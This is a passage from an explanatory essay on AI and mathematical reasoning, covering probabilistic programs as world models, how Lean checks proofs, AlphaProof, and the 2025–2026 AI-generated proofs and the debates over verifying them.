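A language model can also write a program for other software to run. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) proposes having language models translate descriptions into probabilistic programs, which include chance events. Inference software then runs the program to calculate what is likely. The program is a world model that people can read and change.

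One of his examples concerns races between teams of two. A simple program for it might make each athlete strong (2) or weak (1) with equal probability, add up each team's strengths, and let the stronger team win, with ties broken at random. If Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale, the probability that Sam is strong rises from 50% to 69%. Suppose we then hear that Kay had hardly slept. We can add one line that makes Kay count as weak in this race and leave the rest of the program unchanged. The probability that Sam is strong then rises to 80%, because the team would have been unlikely to win unless Sam was strong.

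In the real system, the language model chooses which variables the program needs, such as strength and effort, and writes the code. Tenenbaum and colleagues asked one group of people to invent new facts that might matter, such as a stomach virus or an energy drink. A second group then judged the athletes given these facts. The system did the same, but had to extend its program to include them. Its judgments were much closer to people's than those of a language model that reasoned only in words.

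In another experiment, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned the same descriptions into simulation programs. The average result from a few programs, each run a few times, predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier system had predicted judgments about pictures. Tenenbaum contrasts this with a study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2025), in which leading models that process both images and text struggled to match people's judgments about whether a stack would fall.

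That comparison isn't quite fair, since those models had to judge pictures and had no simulator. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and acknowledges that in the areas where his field's models predict people best, researchers wrote at least part of the code. The experiments also measure how closely a system resembles people, not how often it is right. The program keeps the consequences consistent, but much of the reasoning happens before it runs, when the network supplies the parts. To write the line about Kay, the language model has to account for the fact that a bad night makes an athlete weaker and that this affects what can be inferred about Sam from the race.

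Running such a program gives the probability of an outcome, but it can't establish that the outcome has to happen, for the reason Sloman gave about simulated gears.

### How a computer checks a proof

The odd numbers below 2,000 form a million pairs. A computer could add up every pair in a moment and would get an even number each time, but this wouldn't rule out an exception among larger numbers. A short proof does. An odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so any two odd numbers are 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 for some whole numbers a and b, and

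(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2a + 2b + 2 = 2(a + b + 1)

The sum is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs so that a computer can check them. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by Lean's small set of logical rules. Here, the first step regroups the terms and adds 1 to 1, and the second takes out the common factor. Lean doesn't test these steps with particular numbers. If someone wrote 2(a + b) at the end, Lean would reject the step. An author can leave a gap by typing "sorry", so readers check whether any are left.

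Proofs are broken into steps this small so that checking them no longer takes expertise or persuasion, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. But Lean can't check whether the definitions are the ones the author meant. If someone mistakenly defined an odd number as twice a whole number, Lean would accept a proof that the sum of two "odd" numbers is even, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A person still has to check the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

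### AlphaProof

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reports that a network trained to write Lean proofs solved a variety of school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, went much further using a similar combination of network and proof checker.

At each point in a proof, Lean lists what remains to be proved. AlphaProof's network proposes next steps and estimates how promising the partial proof is. Lean carries out each proposed step or rejects it, and a search program explores the best branches, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero explored moves in chess. When nothing remains to be proved, the system has a proof. Training then makes the network more likely to propose the steps that worked. To provide enough practice, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million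 problems from ordinary language into Lean.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the 2024 Olympiad, and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) describes this as a silver-medal result. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours.

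In this system, Lean guarantees that the proof is correct. A proof found by trying random steps would be just as trustworthy once Lean had accepted it, but a random search would hardly ever find one. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are 100 possible steps at each point, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, too many for any computer to search. If the network always ranks a correct step among its top two, only 2²⁰ sequences remain, or about a million.

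### Proofs without a checker

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limits, without Lean or any other tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former Olympiad winners graded the proofs and gave them 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI ran the test itself. An advanced version of Google's Gemini got the same score with the same kind of method, and the Olympiad's coordinators graded its work.

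The companies then moved on to problems that nobody had solved. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says it did so because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. Those scores are less relevant here because even the research-level problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 require final answers that a program can check, and a model can find the right answer without being able to prove it.

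Judging research proofs is harder than grading an Olympiad. OpenAI tried ten specialised problems in February 2026 and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May, one of its models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten further results from August. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten August results came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

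The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after receiving about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. This and OpenAI's other recent claims have had very different amounts of checking:

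| Result | Lean proof | Checks by people outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | Yes, but it differs from the written proof | A Cambridge team compared the two |
| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | For about 42% of the main results | Experts have found errors in some; nobody has reviewed them all |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | Yes | Experts have begun to study them |
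| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, 26 October | Yes | Five physicists checked that the Lean statement matches the claim |

The 42% figure comes from OpenAI's repository, while Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third. The results without formal proofs are much less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and reports that OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's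 *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

One of the manuscripts concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Its proof still hadn't passed review in late November, according to *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times report. The same summary says Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and it mentions a newspaper report that researchers have verified the proof. This is weak evidence for what would be one of the most important results in mathematics.

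A Lean proof doesn't remove every doubt either. Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge showed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't correspond to the paper it came with. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Lean's check of the code therefore doesn't verify the proof in the paper.

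The Yang–Mills result raises the other problem, which is whether the theorem means what people take it to mean. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and proving that it exists, in the mathematicians' sense, is part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's committee of five physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. He doesn't dispute that the proof passes Lean's check, but he thinks the code proves less than OpenAI's announcement implied, which Lean can't check.

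### Who supplies the necessity?

Someone who agrees with Sloman that statistics can't show what must be true could say that the network produces guesses at proofs, and that we know a guess is correct only after Lean checks it.

This is a fair description of AlphaProof, but not of the Olympiad proofs of 2025, which involved no checker. It doesn't fit one of the October results well either. OpenAI says its models produced the proof behind the Kakeya result on 18 October and the Lean version followed a day later, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). If so, the argument was finished before Lean checked it.

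Luck can't explain long valid proofs. If each step of a 200-step proof had a 90% chance of being right, the whole proof would be valid less than once in a billion attempts. Trying 4,000 problems and publishing only the successes would still be very unlikely to produce one such proof. The model must judge what follows from what far more reliably than that, either by getting steps right the first time or by noticing and fixing its mistakes.

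Companies may have used Lean during training to score the models' proofs. Lean would then be partly responsible for the models' ability to write proofs, but the networks would still have learned from what had worked before, which is also how Sloman thinks evolution produced mathematicians. The premise that systems trained on statistics can arrive only at probabilities is therefore very hard to maintain, because such systems now write proofs, and the conclusion of a valid proof follows necessarily from its assumptions.

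Without a checker, the system can still be wrong about whether its proof is valid, as the withdrawn manuscripts show. Mathematicians can make the same mistake. The startup Axiom Math recently had AI translate into Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that the company says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

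Sloman's premise about structure is better supported. These proofs consist of separable, reusable definitions, lemmas and steps, and the model has to keep track of them over many pages. Some of that structure is in the text, where the model can reread it. But the network still has to choose the next step, so it needs some way to work out which parts to combine.

### Proving without understanding

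Lean checks proofs mechanically, so its approval is no evidence that the system that wrote a proof understands it. Experts often can't follow the new proofs, but their difficulty isn't reliable evidence about the system's understanding either. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The five physicists likewise said that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

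But these reports are about what people understand. A model might grasp an argument and explain it badly, as plenty of mathematicians do. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reports a more suggestive case, in which outside researchers noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs also solves a harder problem than the one the model was working on. If the model didn't notice this itself, it missed something important about its own argument. But mathematicians also overlook consequences of their proofs, so one oversight is only weak evidence that the model didn't understand its argument.

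Changing the problem is a better test of understanding, as with Sloman's gears. In the proof about odd numbers, each number has a 1 left over, and the two leftover 1s make a pair. Anyone who sees this can say at once that the sum of three odd numbers is odd and the sum of a hundred is even, while someone who has only learned to produce the algebra for two numbers might have to start again.

Researchers could run a similar test on the new theorems by removing one assumption from a theorem that a model has proved and asking the model which step of its proof now fails. Lean could check the answer, because it will reject the proof at the first step that needs the missing assumption.
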